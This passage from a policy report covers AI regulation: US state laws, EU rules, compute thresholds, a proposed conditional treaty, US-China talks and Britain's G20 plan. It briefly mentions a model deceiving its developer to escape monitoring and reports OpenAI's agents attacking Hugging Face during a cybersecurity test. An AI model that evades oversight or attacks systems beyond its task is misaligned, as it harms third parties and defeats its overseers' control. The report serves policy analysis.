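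The three state laws mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them. None sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Breaking a published rule is an offence, but a company can still write weak rules or, as Anthropic did in February, replace a strict one. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, though the code of practice that explains how is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

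The fines differ even more than the duties. The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

These states seem to have strengthened each other's rules more than they weakened them. New York copied much of California's law and shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. But California's example also weakened New York's law. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor negotiated a version much closer to California's, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

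### Early signs of compliance

The main developers published safety frameworks to meet the Californian law, though most already had one. A better test of the law is whether anyone acts when a company seems to break its own rules. Because companies write these rules themselves, they can leave room to argue about what the rules mean. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI had rated a new coding model as "High" in cyber capability but released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that, in the group's view, the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

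Incident reporting has a similar weakness. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the best-known AI accident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test but injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether it had to be reported.

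California's law has applied for less than a year, and the other two state laws do not apply yet. It is too early to tell whether these laws will change how developers build models or only what they publish.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can replace state laws with a national one, which lawyers call pre-emption. The result depends on whether the national law sets only a minimum or also bars states from setting stricter rules. States' freedom to go further can change quickly. In June 2025, for example, President Trump signed resolutions that withdrew federal permission for California's latest limits on car exhaust.

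Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws without passing federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

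Developers would also rather follow one national law than fifty state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A national floor would bind more companies than the state laws do, but this draft would require the government to present proof that existing tests can rarely provide.

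### Four ways to keep a floor from giving way

A government or company that expects others to break a rule has little reason to keep it. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report help to compare the remedies. Each side gets 3 if both keep their safeguards and 1 if both cut them. If only one side cuts its safeguards, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Under a conditional commitment, A promises to keep its safeguards as long as B does. If B secretly cuts its safeguards, B gets 4 until A notices and 1 afterwards. If the cheating stays hidden for a fraction *f* of the time, B's average payoff is 4*f* + (1 − *f*), which exceeds the 3 it would get by keeping its safeguards only if *f* is above two-thirds. A's threat to respond can therefore deter cheating even when detection is slow. However, this calculation assumes that B gains no lasting advantage from its head start,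 and an AI developer might gain one.

Treaties often take effect only once certain countries, or countries with a large enough share of the regulated activity, have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the gases it controlled. The nuclear test ban treaty needs all 44 countries on a list to ratify it, so any one of them can block it. An AI agreement would probably have to include both the United States and China, but giving many other countries the same veto would be unwise.

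Members of an agreement can refuse to trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty's members did with CFCs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The paper also cites research which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

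A regulator can put pressure on a company that sells its model as a service by threatening to block the service. This has little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download, or on a developer whose home market is large enough to sustain it.

**Liability.** In the payoff table, cutting safeguards earns one extra unit whatever the other side does. A penalty removes this gain if its size times the chance of having to pay it is more than one unit. If skipping three months of tests is worth $100 million to a company, and courts or regulators catch one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

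Damages can reach such sums where fines cannot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A revised EU law on defective products treats software as a product and covers items sold from 9 December 2026. But courts act after the harm, and no company can pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which a common floor is most needed to prevent.

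**Verification.** The other three remedies depend on someone noticing a violation. Most proposals for AI verification start with computing power, because governments can trace and count chips much more easily than they can inspect software.

### What a count of chips can reveal

The total computation used in training equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and about 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, one H100 completes about 10²¹ operations in 29 days.

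Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds for regulating a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and others 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The table shows how many such chips a developer would need to cross each threshold in 29 days.

| Threshold (operations) | Proposal or law | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
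| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 100,000 |

A site with 100,000 of these chips draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so satellites, grid records and customs data could help to reveal it. These methods could not detect one chip on its own. A low threshold would cover more models, but inspectors could enforce only a high one with any confidence. Each year, faster chips and better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed, so a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time, which would make it harder to police.

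Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods by how feasible they are now. Customs and financial records come first, then remote sensing, then on-site inspections. Mechanisms built into the chips come last because they need more research and might require owners to replace or refit hardware already in use. All of these methods can help reveal that a large training run is under way, but someone still has to go inside to learn whether the developer has tested the model or protected it from theft.

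### A conditional treaty, step by step

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that combines these methods with audits. Under it, a country's duty to pause would depend on what auditors find in a model, whereas the promises above depend on whether a rival has paused.

1. The member countries set a threshold of computing power. Their AI safety institutes decide how to calculate it and revise it as technology changes.
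2. Companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are and report how much each one uses. Authorities also track sales of chips. These records show who is training a model above the threshold.
3. Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously.
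4. If an institute determines that the model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the country where it is being developed must make sure that work on it pauses.
5. Inspectors, preferably from an international body, check that countries are carrying this out. They could make routine visits or, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, demand access when they suspect a violation.

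Broad scientific assessments, like those of the UN Panel and the Safety Report, would help the treaty's members decide where to put the threshold and what counts as unacceptable. The trigger in the fourth step is also a scientific finding, but it concerns one model, so no review of published research can supply it.

The wording of the trigger leaves open who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause begins when an institute determines that the model does pose one, which puts the burden on the institute. In most hard cases, neither has been established. In August, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capability, but it had not shown that the model did. OpenAI would have had to stop under the first reading but could have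 carried on under the second.

One answer is to agree on the test before anyone knows the result. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise make a biological weapon. But such a trial is slow, and its designers would need a safe substitute for the real task.

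Trust between the institutes is a harder problem. An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so Chinese officials would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Each institute would also be judging a company that its own government wants to succeed. Joint teams or jointly designed tests would give each government more reason to believe the results. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military models too, which would make deep access even harder to get.

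Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce some of these measures fairly soon, such as audits of security and governance and checks on who rents computing power. The full treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, so it is best read as a plan to have ready. The researchers consider incident reporting crucial because people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm.

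### What Washington and Beijing want

Chatham House gives three reasons why neither the United States nor China has signed anything similar. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself, so it sees no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' inner workings and training methods. Both think the winner of the race might gain a decisive strategic advantage. A shared account of the risks would not remove any of these obstacles.

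The two countries also disagree about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can save much of the cost of discovering how to produce them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

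Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

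Independent researchers could help settle how much of the gap distillation explains, but the governments would still disagree about whether it is theft. Distillation also weakens any floor based on computing power. A company that trains on the answers of a rival's model needs less computing power, so it may stay below the threshold, and it can copy the model's abilities without its safeguards.

### What China has proposed

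China has binding AI rules at home and has made detailed proposals abroad, though Western writers sometimes treat it only as a rival that would ignore a limit. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments for some public services, and separate rules make companies label AI-generated content. China also published a global governance initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization.

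The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for rules centred on the UN. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies. They want a framework that is safe, includes poorer countries and makes clear who is responsible for what. They also argue that American export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

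The last point serves China's interests, since the controls are aimed at China. But the paper treats loss of control as a serious danger rather than a Western excuse to hold China back. China and the United States are therefore closer on the science than on what to do about it. China favours global rules through the UN but, according to Chatham House, rejects the inspections needed to enforce them. The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's members and prefers to deal with China directly.

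### The talks of 2026

Direct talks between China and the United States made some progress in the autumn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in September. Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

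The United States and China did not agree on what to call their AI safety channel. China calls it a dialogue on AI, while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence". A disagreement over which incidents the channel covers would matter much more than the name. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

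US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

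The November agreement is broader than the one on nuclear weapons, and it concerns the military uses that the UN Panel is not allowed to study. But the report of it comes from one official, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on. In Shenzhen, Trump also told other leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

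Because AI is now part of the trade negotiations, each side can offer concessions on other subjects in return for restraint on AI. But a trade dispute could also end the safety talks. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

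Chatham House argued in March that governments might cooperate only after a crisis. The September agreement is consistent with that, since it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders were also trying to preserve a trade truce. They have not agreed on anything that an inspector could check, so Chatham House's account of the deadlock still largely holds.

### The Manchester Compact

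Britain hopes to turn such statements into something wider. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, first offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global deal in September (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he set out a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

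- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third resemble duties that already exist in the EU, California or Illinois, so governments would have laws to copy. The first is much harder. The UK AI Security Institute had just told Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A rule that no developer can currently meet would have to act as a ban, set a goal for research or have no practical effect.

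That letter is a good example of a scientific assessment reaching a leader while a decision was still open. Burnham asked the institute to publish it on the day he made his proposal. The institute will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the assessment comes from one government's institute, and other countries may want their experts to check it before they use it in negotiations.

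Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The argument for this order is that Britain has a small share of the industry, so a strict British law might lead developers to delay releasing their models there without changing how they build them.

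The history of other common floors mostly favours passing laws in one jurisdiction before seeking a wider agreement. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and its companies then wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. California regulated exhaust before Congress did. A national law gives companies a reason to support an international one, and it shows other governments that the rules are workable. Britain could pass narrow duties on reporting and outside checks now and leave limits on development to the negotiations.

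Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the Compact needs the support of the United States and China. Both might accept four broad principles, especially if there were no inspections. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would resist anything stricter.

### Whether a floor needs a baseline first

Governments have already agreed on a lot without a shared account of the science. California, New York and Illinois passed AI laws without waiting for the UN Panel. Biden and Xi could agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons without agreeing on how capable it was, because neither wanted to give up that control.

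In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for building on such piecemeal efforts. They think AI changes too quickly for one central body to govern, and prefer many overlapping groups of governments, companies and experts. If one group fails, others can continue, and governments can learn from the differences between groups. They expect the deepest cooperation among allies and only narrow agreements between the United States and China, which is roughly what has happened since.

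The groups could harden into opposing blocs. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by China and the G7, a group of rich democracies, could split technical standards. Developers would then face two sets of minimum standards, and each bloc could accuse the other of having the weaker set. A network also has no obvious way to bind a country that joins none of the strict groups.

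Contrary to Kerry and colleagues on the science, Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without "shared basic assessments of risk". That is too strong as a general rule, given what governments have agreed, but it is more convincing for rules that restrict development. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still require companies to report incidents and admit auditors, since these duties help governments find out. A duty to pause is hard to enforce unless governments agree on which result triggers it and whose tests count.

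Even a simple duty to report incidents requires some agreement. Washington and Beijing, for example, could use their new channel without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, but they need the same definition of an incident. Experts could write that definition much sooner than they could complete a full assessment of AI.

The same is true of the crisis preparations that Chatham House recommends. It wants governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, so that they can adopt them quickly when the political mood changes. Negotiators can write these drafts while they still disagree about how likely the crisis is. But after an accident, each government will be tempted to argue that its own companies did not cross the red lines, so the drafts need to specify what will be measured, and by whom, before anyone knows whom the results will implicate.
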